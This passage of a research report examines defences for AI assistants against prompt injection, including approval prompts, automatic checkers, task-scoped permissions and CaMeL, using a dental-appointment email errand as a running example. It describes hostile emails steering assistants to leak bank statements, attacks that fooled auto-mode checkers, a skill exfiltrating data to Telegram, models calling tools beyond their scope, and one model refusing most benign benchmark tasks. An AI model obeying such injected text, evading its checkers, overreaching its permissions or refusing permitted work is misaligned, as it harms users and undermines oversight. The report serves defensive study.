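Parker explained that Chrome launched with only part of the design, tracking just the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them. The first version restricted where the agent could click and type but did not keep a separate list of sites the agent could only read. In August 2026, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that the critic was part of auto browse, Chrome's feature for automating tasks, and that Google was limiting agents to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task".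 Berschadski did not mention separate read-only and read-writable sets, so it is unclear whether Chrome now enforces both.

Even in the full design, Origin Sets alone would not stop the stranger's email about bank statements. The malicious email, the clinic's message and the bank statements all share the webmail account's origin, where the agent may read and write, so it could forward the statements without leaving the site. The outcome depends on the critic, which should flag the forwarding as unrelated to a dentist, and on the user, who should be asked to confirm the message.

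### Do people read what they approve?

Approval requests give a person the final decision, but they may be a less reliable safeguard than they look. The best evidence on how people use them comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. In early 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests. By August, the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

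A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful reader will approve 97 of them. The longer plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before it starts work are better evidence. Users reject 39 per cent of them, which suggests that people read some requests closely, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

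Anthropic therefore ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. They rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

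Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model decides whether an action may go ahead.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **The tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **The tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Also requiring the human tester's approval would have stopped only six more.

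These results may exaggerate how badly people would protect their own mailboxes. The testers had no real project to lose, and a computer command is harder to understand than a request to send bank statements to an unknown address. Someone who sees three requests a day may also read them more carefully than someone who has just seen fifty. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the alternative. But none of this easily explains the drop within sessions, which suggests that companies should save approval requests for the few actions that matter most.

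People also try to avoid the requests. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that asks too often can leave users with no checks at all.

### When a model does the checking

Companies are responding by letting models make more of the approval decisions. Codex's Auto-review stops for a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the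 default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, although its published figures concern coding.

According to Anthropic's technical account, auto mode at its introduction used a fast filter that decided whether to block each action and leaned towards blocking. If it blocked something, a slower model with time to reason considered the action again. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. The second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent, which made the tool much less annoying but also less safe. In a set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the complete system missed 17 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for the filter alone.

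In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. The same mistake could occur with a mailbox assistant. Someone who asks it to "sort out" a dental appointment may want the appointment confirmed, moved or cancelled, and a check that only tests whether an action relates to the dentist would allow all three.

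Like Chrome's critic, auto mode's checker works from limited information. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the files and web pages the assistant has read, so text hidden in them can't influence it directly. But it also can't trace where a detail came from. If the assistant proposes to write to a new address for the clinic, the checker may be unable to determine whether the clinic or a stranger supplied it. Showing the checker the email would help, but would also expose it to the stranger's instructions.

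Attackers can find other weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks and found ways past it. After Anthropic strengthened the system, auto mode's miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. OpenAI's testers also managed to mislead Auto-review, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security and would not reliably catch a model that was deliberately hiding its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or act inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check.

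There is good evidence that models themselves are improving. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had hired, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on several models. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models with auto mode on. Without it, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03 per cent of attempts with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review, so Auto-review reduced successful attacks by more than two-thirds. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, which may have changed its result.

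Those rates are far below most of the ones in CONVERSE, but Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against an older Claude model rather than the newer ones. And a model that ignores hidden commands may still answer the polite, plausible questions that CONVERSE used.

Several imperfect checks can work well together. Suppose a malicious message has a chance p of deceiving the assistant, the automatic check misses a share m of the resulting actions, and the user approves a share a of those that remain. If the failures are independent, the chance that the attack succeeds is

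p × m × a

If p is 1 per cent, m is 10 per cent and a is 86 per cent, about nine in 10,000 malicious messages succeed. Without the user approval step, ten would succeed, so the automatic check stops far more attacks than user approval does. A better model would reduce both p and m.

In practice, the assistant, the checker and the user are unlikely to fail independently. A request that deceives the assistant will often look reasonable to the checker and the user too, and in Chrome the planner and the critic are both Gemini models that may share weaknesses. If the checker misses half of the messages that deceive the assistant, for example, the number that succeed rises from about nine to 43 in 10,000. The protection from limiting access doesn't depend on these probabilities.

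### Which checks limit reading

Most of these checks cover actions but not reading. Claude Code's auto mode included reading and searching files on a list of safe tools that could run without review by the checking model. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a similar division in agents for businesses. Actions that change something require a person's approval by default, while the data an agent can read depends on its connected apps and their permissions. Berschadski writes that an agent in Chrome's business version can't reach data that its user isn't allowed to see. This prevents employees from using an agent to get around their restrictions, but the agent can still reach everything its user can.

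Some controls do restrict reading, though most of them work on whole apps or websites.

| Control | What it limits in reading | What it limits in acting | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always ask" for a connected app | Each request to read, if the user refuses | Each change, if the user refuses | Anything the user approves without thinking |
| Permission to open a website | Sites the user has not allowed | The same sites | Misuse of a site already allowed |
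| Approval before a payment or booking | Nothing | The payment or booking | A sensible-looking purchase based on false information |
| User Alignment Critic | Visits to irrelevant new sites | Actions that don't serve the user's goal | A harmful action that appears to serve the goal |
| Origin Sets, as designed | Sites unrelated to the task | Sites where the agent has no need to act | Harm within one site, such as a mailbox |
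| Lockdown Mode | Live websites and live connectors | Most contact with outside services | A false answer given to the user |

Companies that combine several data sources can also leave gaps between controls. OpenAI warns administrators that restrictions on what ChatGPT does directly in an app may not cover information it retrieves from a synced copy of the same data. An administrator who blocks one route to a document might reasonably but wrongly think ChatGPT can't access it.

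"Always ask" is the only control in the table that could block one search of a mailbox while allowing another. But it depends on the user, who may get several approval requests during one errand and soon stop reading them. A company could instead use an automatic check that shows a critic the user's request and each proposed search before the mail service runs it. If the user asked about a dental appointment, the critic could block a search for bank statements without asking the user. It might also block useful searches, though, like the one for old dinner bookings in Google's restaurant example.

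## Can permissions be narrowed to the task?

A control that allows a search for the dentist's message but blocks one for bank statements depends on a rough idea of what information the task requires. Supporters of least privilege think software can usually work this out from the request. Supporters of broad access doubt it, because the most useful fact is often one nobody would have thought to list. Researchers have begun to test whether software can do this, mostly with fictional users and invented tasks.

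### Why OAuth scopes are too coarse

When ChatGPT requests the gmail.modify scope, the user must either grant it or do without the connection. The request doesn't tell Google that the task is only to send one reply to a dental clinic. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the difference between an operator and an operation. An operator is a type of action, such as sending an email. An operation is that action with its details filled in, such as emailing the clinic to confirm an appointment at 4:30 on the 14th. OAuth scopes cover operators, so an assistant allowed to send the confirmation is also allowed to send bank statements to a stranger.

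Google has separate Gmail scopes for reading and for sending. An app with only those two couldn't move messages to the trash, but it could still read every message and write to anyone. A rule that allowed replies only to people who have already written to the user would still let the app reply to a stranger who had emailed the user.

Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes wouldn't solve this. There are far too many combinations of recipient, amount and date to list, and some values don't exist when the user grants access. No menu of permissions could include "a quarter of my Citi balance", or the date of a dental appointment that is in a message nobody has opened yet. A newer standard called Rich Authorization Requests lets an app ask for permission with exact values, but it needs all of them in advance. The user would have to confirm each step of an errand with several steps, and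 people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

### Authorising one operation at a time

Sharma and colleagues propose a replacement called PAUTH, in which the user's request serves as the permission. In their example, a user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. The user digitally signs this text so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.

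At Chase, a language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted language. The model works only from the request and a description of the available tools, so a malicious email or web page can't reach it. Ordinary software then extracts the part of the program that determines the transfer, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice. Chase's slice permits one payment of a quarter of the Citi balance to the user's Citi account, provided the balance is over $1,000.

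When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that records where the number came from. The agent passes the envelope to Chase with a request to transfer $300. Chase checks the signature, the condition and the arithmetic, then makes the payment. If the agent asks for $301, or tries to pay someone called John, the request doesn't match the slice and Chase asks the user.

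The researchers tested PAUTH on 100 tasks in banking, travel, shopping and office work, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. PAUTH stopped all 634 calls and let 71 of the 100 tasks run without asking the user anything. The other 29 tasks left out details or pointed to them indirectly. One asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" in Slack, a workplace chat service. After the researchers rewrote the 29 tasks to include the details, such as the colleague's name and the two channels, all 100 ran.

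PAUTH's perfect record on the 634 calls is partly due to its design. When it can't match a call, it asks the user, so a mistake in translation will usually cause an unnecessary question rather than a theft. The test also assumed that the request was sound. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that a request may have more than one reasonable slice, and that a manipulated prompt can lead to a broader slice than the user intended. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and rely on the user to review each task carefully before signing it. That is a lot to expect of users, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved.

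The dental errand belongs with the 29 because the clinic's address and the date are in an email, and PAUTH treats any value that a model extracts from text as unpredictable. The mail service would therefore need the user's approval before sending the reply. Alternatively, the assistant could find the message first and then submit a fuller request, such as "Confirm 14 March at 4.30 pm with reception@clinic.example", with the added details highlighted for the user to check, and the user's approval would authorise only that reply.

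However, the assistant can write the fuller request only after searching the mailbox under some earlier, wider permission. If the stranger's email deceived it during that search, the highlighted address might be the stranger's. A user who missed this would send the stranger the time of a dental appointment, a much smaller loss than the bank statements. PAUTH therefore narrows what an assistant can send far more than what it has to read.

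PAUTH also reduces privacy, because every service involved receives the text of the request. If a user mentions a medical reason for moving a meeting, the calendar service would receive that information too. Services would also have to support PAUTH. Google, for example, would have to add it to Gmail. Otherwise, the user would have to trust an intermediary that held the ordinary OAuth permission and checked each call before passing it on.

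### Predicting permissions from the request

A less ambitious system can choose from a short list of permissions instead of working out the exact operation. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a classifier that reads a description of the task and predicts which of 15 permissions it needs. The agent has no influence on this choice, because a compromised agent would invent reasons to get every permission. The system grants risky permissions, such as sending email outside the company, only when the classifier is very confident. It requires less confidence for harmless ones, such as reading the company's internal wiki, so that common tasks don't fail.

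An attacker who can change the task description can still obtain more permissions than the task needs. The damage is limited because the agent's role in the company restricts which permissions it can have, and separate rules forbid certain combinations.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that least privilege for each task is now feasible. Companies used to set permissions by role because nobody could redo an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions as it assigns the work. This is a good argument for a company whose agents do a limited range of jobs. It helps a personal assistant less, because even if the software correctly predicted that the dental errand needs a "read email" permission, that permission would open the whole mailbox.

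Much of these systems' safety comes from setting permissions before the software reads a stranger's text, so that the text can't influence the decision. CapScope, a research system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), also forecasts permissions before the model has read any files. But at that point the software has the least information about the task.

### When no set of permissions is the smallest

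Even if everyone agrees on which calls a task requires, there may be no single smallest set of permissions that allows them. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined this using Google's and Microsoft's published tables of what each permission allows. Xu counts one set of permissions as smaller than another only if the larger set allows everything the smaller one does, and more. A set is minimal for a task if it allows the required calls and no smaller set does. Two minimal sets may each allow something the other doesn't, in which case neither is smaller.

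For example, an agent that needs to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, could use either of two scopes.

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Methods it allows | 286 | 565 |
| Services it reaches | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that can change something | 144 | 61 |

Someone worried about leaks might prefer the left-hand scope, and someone worried about damage the right-hand one. Least privilege doesn't settle the choice.

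Xu built tasks from groups of related methods in the tables. Of 2,822 tasks for Google's services, 3.2 per cent had no single smallest set of scopes. For Graph, Microsoft's main interface, the figure was between 29.8 and 33.3 per cent, depending on the type of access. The tasks follow the structure of the tables rather than what people ask assistants to do, so these are not the rates users would meet. But they suggest that the problem depends heavily on how a company designs its scopes, and that Google's finer scopes cause it less often.

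Where the problem does arise, the minimal sets can differ greatly in how much they allow. An agent that manages projects in Firebase, Google's service for building apps, could hold a minimal set that allows 248 operations or another that allows 12,247. It isn't always clear which set is riskier. Xu compared pairs of competing sets by the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services and whether they include administrative powers. In 28.7 per cent of Google's pairs, one set was riskier by one measure but less risky by another.

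MiniScope, a framework that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, selects the permission scopes for an agent's plan. According to Xu, it works out which scopes contain which others across ten applications, then uses an integer program to make the selection. An integer program finds the combination of yes-or-no choices that minimizes a chosen quantity while meeting a list of conditions. Here, each choice is whether to include a scope, and the condition is that every planned call has a scope that allows it. MiniScope then asks the user to approve the result.

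The answer depends on what the designer chooses to minimize. A program of this kind would choose the bigquery scope in the table if it minimized the number of methods, and the other scope if it minimized the number of methods that change something. Xu observes that MiniScope does not discuss whether there is only one best answer, and recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the set. That would suit a company's administrator better than someone trying to confirm a dental appointment.

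This finding is a weaker objection to least privilege than it first appears. Both BigQuery scopes are far narrower than access to everything in a Google account, and a designer can reasonably pick either and explain why. The lack of any mailbox scope limited to one message or one recipient is a much bigger obstacle than a tie between two scopes.

### What people agree to share

Another way to set limits is to learn them from the user. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. They chose the tools and data that the assistant would need for various requests, then answered 20 questions about sharing data by choosing always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. The questions covered eight areas of life, including health, travel and finance, and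 warned participants that the assistant might ask for too much. In five of the questions, it also asked for data that the task didn't need.

People often gave the wrong permission, usually by sharing too much. Nine in ten participants shared unnecessary data in at least 15.4 per cent of the requests they saw, and only 3 per cent never did so. Withholding data that the task needed was less common, but only 8.9 per cent of participants avoided it completely. Participants were more careful with some information. When the task required a child's name, they refused to share it 65.1 per cent of the time, and when it required a Social Security number, they refused about 46 per cent of the time.

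Some of the oversharing came from misunderstanding. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time. When they correctly recognised that the data was unnecessary, they still shared it more than a third of the time. A person's response to a permission prompt therefore shows what they are willing to share, which may be much more than the task requires.

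Wu and colleagues then used a language model to predict the answers, giving it each person's earlier decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly. It correctly predicted 85.1 per cent of the decisions to always or never share. On the 25.9 per cent of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4 per cent of the time. Without the person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9 per cent, and a history of one to four requests raised that by 10.8 percentage points.

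About 69 per cent of the decisions in the data were to share, so a program that always answered "share" would have been right more often than the model without a history. It would also have shared everything that people wanted to keep private. The full model answered "share" in 15.2 per cent of the cases where the person had refused. That error rate is too high for passport numbers, though it might be acceptable for taste in films.

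The study gives useful evidence that people's preferences are fairly consistent, and a system could use them to avoid asking the same question repeatedly. But the participants were responding to invented situations, with none of their own data at risk. Predicting consent also doesn't limit access to what a task needs. If someone would happily share their whole calendar with the dentist's booking service, a system that predicted this perfectly would share the whole calendar, even if the booking needed only part of it.

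### How much models take when nothing stops them

If software can't work out the limits in advance, the model might keep to them by itself. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models go beyond the request when they have more tools than they need. The paper calls this over-authorization, and it happens without an attacker. For example, a banking assistant asked for the balance of a current account might also look up recent transactions, savings and card numbers.

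The benchmark has 720 episodes in eight areas: banking, health care, shopping, email and calendars, human resources, smart homes, travel and social media. Each area has six tools. In health care, for example, one tool returns medical appointments and another returns test results. Two people independently marked the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each of 240 original requests, and agreed on more than 90 per cent of them. The researchers then wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of each request, all with the same correct set of tools. A program scored the models by comparing the tools they called with that set.

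The researchers explain the extra calls with a simple model of a cautious decision. Suppose a tool has a probability θ of being needed. Omitting a needed tool costs c⁻, and calling an unneeded one costs c⁺. The expected cost of omitting the tool is θc⁻, and the expected cost of calling it is (1 − θ)c⁺. Calling is the better choice when

θc⁻ > (1 − θ)c⁺

If r is the cost of omitting a needed tool divided by the cost of calling an unneeded one, this means calling every tool whose probability of being needed is above the threshold

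τ = 1/(1 + r)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, r is 1 and the model should call only tools that are more likely than not to be needed. If an omission is nine times as bad as an unnecessary call, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The model then calls a tool with a 15 per cent chance of being needed, because omitting it has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and calling it has an expected loss of 0.85. Most of the tools it calls at that probability will be unnecessary.

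Nobody has measured r inside a model, and Zhang and colleagues offer the formula as an interpretation of the behaviour rather than a proven cause. The interpretation is plausible because users notice at once when an answer lacks something but rarely find out that the assistant looked up too much. A company that trains its model to please users may therefore teach it to treat omissions as the worse mistake.

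All seven models called more tools than the requests required.

| Model | Tools called for each tool needed | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 1.50 | 95% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.65 | 97% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 1.65 | 90% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.74 | 96% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.96 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 2.39 | 96% |

DeepSeek-v3 looks the most restrained, probably because it called fewer tools of every kind; it also missed a fifth of the tools it needed. On average, the models made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per episode. They did best with email and calendars, where the ratio was 1.27, and worst with smart homes, at 2.37.

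The wording of the request had the largest effect on how many tools the models called. They called almost exactly the right tools when requests were precise, but 2.7 times as many as needed when requests were vague. The ratio of tools called to tools needed also rose as the number of available tools grew from four to 24, then levelled off at about two, because most of the tools added after that were irrelevant to the request. Connecting a smart thermostat may therefore have little effect on how an assistant handles a banking question, while connecting another bank account may have more.

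When Zhang and colleagues told the models to follow the principle of least privilege, the average ratio fell from 1.72 to 1.18, but the models also missed more of the tools they needed. Giving them an exact list of permitted tools almost eliminated the excess without this drawback. This requires someone to know the exact list, and when the researchers added unnecessary tools to it, the models used more of them. A roughly correct list still keeps an assistant away from everything outside it, but the model will probably use any unnecessary tools left on it.

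The researchers also tested a method called SelfAudit, which needs no such list. The model plans its calls, points to the words in the request that justify each one, and removes any call it can't justify. In tests on four models with moderate and vague requests, SelfAudit reduced the exposure of private data by 43 per cent, measured by the categories of personal data that unnecessary calls returned. Calls per needed tool fell less, from 2.28 to 1.68. The models also missed more of the tools they needed, 11 per cent compared with 6 per cent without SelfAudit.

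Most of the reduction in exposure came from removing calls. When the models only had to justify their plans, exposure rose by 9 per cent, apparently because they tended to keep a call once they had written down a reason for it. Vague requests also made almost anything easy to justify. Asked for "the latest on my social media", one model kept the account settings because they were part of "my social media". Since SelfAudit is a set of instructions to the same model, a malicious email that deceives the model could also defeat the audit.

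The benchmark's standard is deliberately literal. For the vague request "Give me an update on my finances", the right answer is only the balance of the current account, though many people who asked that would also want to hear about their savings. By the same standard, Gemini's use of the Oklahoma road trips to recommend tyres would be a mistake.

To check the standard, Zhang and colleagues took 340 of the extra calls and asked people whether they would have wanted each one. People didn't want 71.2 per cent of them, had no strong view on 17 per cent and welcomed 11.8 per cent. For vague requests, they didn't want 63.9 per cent and welcomed 15.6 per cent. The literal standard therefore exaggerates the problem, but not by much. A strict limit on reading would also sometimes block help that people would have liked.

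### When the broader tool is easier to use

Assistants increasingly rely on skills, which are packages of instructions, and sometimes code, for a type of job. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models choose the narrowest skill that is sufficient for a task, and then whether they stay within it. In the email tests, a skill called email-observe can count unread messages but can't open them. Another, email-manage, can also count them, but it can move, delete and send messages in bulk too. The broader skills and tools usually require the model to supply fewer details, which encourages models to choose them.

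The results below come from models available in spring 2026 and may not apply to later ones. Failures include cases where the model did nothing, as GPT-5.5 did for 17.5 per cent of the skill requests. Apart from GPT-5.4's choice of tools, nearly all the other failures in the table came from choosing something too broad.

| Model | Failed to choose a suitable email skill | Failed to stay within the skill when choosing tools |
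|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 37.0% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 38.5% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.5% | 65.8% |

The models were not told to prefer the narrowest skill, so the middle column measures their default behaviour rather than their ability. Models can do much better when instructed. Xu told six leading models to pick the set of permissions that granted the least additional authority, and they chose a minimal set in 99 per cent of 1,708 decisions.

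The last column is more worrying because the models had read a document explaining what the skill could and couldn't do, and they still chose tools beyond it. Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on the model's reading of its instructions to limit permissions and must enforce the limits elsewhere. The scoring may be somewhat harsh, since it assumes that each request has one correct set of tools, and two reviewers who checked 200 of the answers disagreed on seven. But such rare disagreements can't account for failure rates of 37 to 66 per cent.

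Some skills are designed to do more than the task requires. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that records a user's periods of concentrated work and charts them. It also includes an instruction to send the report and the user's command history to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram. The researchers' system tests a skill by removing a suspect action and running the skill on a range of likely requests. If the user still gets what they asked for, the task didn't need the action. The system also checks whether the request authorised the action, because an action that is excessive for one request can be necessary for another, as when the user asks for a report to be sent to Telegram.

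Of 68,312 published skills, 6,590, or nearly 10 per cent, did more than at least one task required. SkillScope rewrote skills so that the excess actions ran only when a request needed them, which cut those actions by 88.56 per cent without causing any test task to fail. This approach establishes what a task needs by experiment rather than by prediction. It suits a published skill, which many people use for similar jobs, better than a request that one person will make once.

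### Which tasks software can scope

Software can set tight limits when the request contains the details. It does worse when the details are in the user's data, and worst when the user hasn't decided what they want.

| Request | What software can fix at the start | What it can't fix yet |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $40 to Anna's saved account | The payee, the amount and a single payment | Nothing |
| Tell me if my internet bill goes up | Access to one provider's bills | Nothing, unless the provider changes its address |
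| Find my dental appointment and confirm it | A search for one kind of message, then one reply | The date, and perhaps the clinic's address |
| Sort out the dentist | Very little | Whether to confirm, move or cancel |
| Suggest restaurants near my hotel | A ban on sending or booking anything | Which old emails, photos and bookings would help |

The dental errand works best in two stages. In the first, the assistant can search the mailbox but can't send anything. In the second, it can send one confirmation to one address. If the clinic is in the user's contacts, the software can take the address from there instead of from an email, so the stranger can't influence it, though the stranger might still supply a false date. The search also needs a limit, but a looser one than the reply, because relevant messages may not contain the word "dentist".

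The restaurant request has no such natural limit on what the assistant reads, and neither does proactive help. As with the television refund, software can still limit the action, here to booking one table.

How well this would work in daily use is still unknown. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and argues that evaluations should measure wrongly blocked actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. PAUTH's 29 interrupted tasks and SelfAudit's missed tools are early signs of these problems, but neither result comes from people using their own mailboxes.

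The simplest way to handle a vague request is often to ask the user what they mean. In the OverAct tests, telling models to ask when a request was unclear reduced the ratio to 1.09, the lowest of any method that didn't require an exact list. The models appeared to finish fewer tasks, but only because the benchmark never answered their questions. If a user who said "Sort out the dentist" answers "move it to next week," software can limit the assistant's permissions to that task. An assistant working overnight can't get that answer until the user wakes up, so it has to leave the appointment alone or guess.

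## What capability-based access control costs and what it prevents

Even if software can work out what access a task needs, it still has to enforce those limits while letting the assistant finish the task. Supporters of broad access doubt that strict limits leave a usable product. Most of the evidence comes from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research system that *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced, and from systems adapted from it or similar to it. CaMeL lets an assistant read widely but controls how it uses what it reads.

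### How CaMeL works

According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025), CaMeL builds on Willison's April 2023 proposal to divide an assistant between two models. Only a model without tools reads text that a stranger might have written, while the other model can use tools.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL develops this. The first model, the planner, receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It finishes the program before anything opens the mailbox. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from a message, the interpreter passes the message to the second model, the reader, which returns a value such as a date. The interpreter stores that value under a name, and the planner never sees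 it.

The interpreter also labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Like the tickets that Hardy wanted for the compiler, they stay out of reach of whatever might misuse them, but they belong to pieces of data rather than to programs. Tracking data in this way is called information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a similar Microsoft system called FIDES and give the usual rule for combining labels. If a value z comes from x and y, only people who may read both x and y may read z:

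readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Anna and Ben may read one message, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call and the labels on its contents and allows or refuses the call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that stops an email containing private data from going to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

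### The dental appointment with a hostile email

For the dental errand, the planner might write a program like this:

```
messages = search_email("dental appointment")
date     = ask_reader("When is the appointment?", messages)
clinic   = ask_reader("What is the clinic's address?", messages)
send_email(clinic, "I confirm my appointment on " + date)
```

Suppose the search returns the clinic's message and the stranger's, which contains the instruction to forward bank statements. The model that reads them may well try to follow that instruction, but it cannot search the mailbox or send anything. The program doesn't search for bank statements and sends only one email, and nothing in a message can add a step to it, so the theft fails even though the models are as easy to deceive as before.

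A better-informed stranger would try to change a value instead. The email could claim to come from the clinic and give a new address for confirmations. If the reader returns that address, the program runs as written and the reply goes to the stranger. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, but the interpreter has labeled the address as coming from untrusted mail, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient will block the call or prompt the user.

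The same policy would interrupt a legitimate request, because the real clinic's address also came from the mail. The user would have to confirm the address unless the clinic is in their contacts.

The rule about readers can also be too strict. The reader model saw both messages, so the interpreter has to treat the date as coming from both. The user and the clinic may read one message, and the user and the stranger may read the other, so only the user may read the date. A policy based on this rule alone would refuse to tell the clinic the date of its own appointment. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by allowing data to be sent if every recipient may already read it, or if the decision to send it, including the choice of recipient, came from trusted information.

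Labels can't establish whether a date is correct. If the stranger's email says that the clinic has moved the appointment to the 21st, and the reader returns that date, the assistant will pass every check and confirm the wrong day with the user's clinic. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in email summaries, where a malicious message could make the reader return nothing. A policy could require the date to be trusted as well, but then the user would have to approve almost every errand that begins with an email.

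### How many tasks the assistant still finishes

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Later tests by other researchers have found reductions in performance ranging from modest to severe.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents, with another agent coordinating them, and ran CaMeL on each. They left out the data policies, so the losses come from fixing the plan in advance rather than from refused calls. They tested each model on 949 combinations of task and attack.

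| Model | Tasks done without CaMeL | Tasks done with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, leaving out tasks it refused | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0% |

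Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. If these refusals count as failures, CaMeL reduced the model's success rate from 69.1 to 53.6 per cent.

CaMeL reduces task completion much less with the newest models, which are better at writing a complete program in advance. But those models also resist attacks better without it. GPT-5.5 alone withstood all 949 attacks in the benchmark, so on this evidence a company that added CaMeL would lose about 15 per cent of the tasks it could otherwise finish and gain no security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against that conclusion because the benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance, and in a large test, people who adapted their attacks had some success against every leading model.

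*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) supports the warning. None of the original AgentDojo attacks selected for its tests succeeded against a recent model, but 17.5 per cent of newly written ones did. CaMeL cut that to 2.5 per cent, though the assistant completed only 27.5 per cent of its tasks. PromptArmor, a rival defence that uses a model to look for attacks, let 7.5 per cent succeed while the assistant completed 90 per cent of its tasks. Many companies would reasonably prefer PromptArmor on those figures. However, an attacker can keep rewording a message until PromptArmor's model misses it. This doesn't work against CaMeL because a message can't add steps to its program, however it is worded.

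Small models do worst with CaMeL. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran it on 15 models whose weights anyone can download, most of them small. The models completed an average of 24.9 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 59.4 per cent without it. Many of the programs they wrote for CaMeL didn't run, and one model failed to produce a usable program in 68 per cent of attempts. Even so, only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded with CaMeL, compared with 2,322 against the undefended models.

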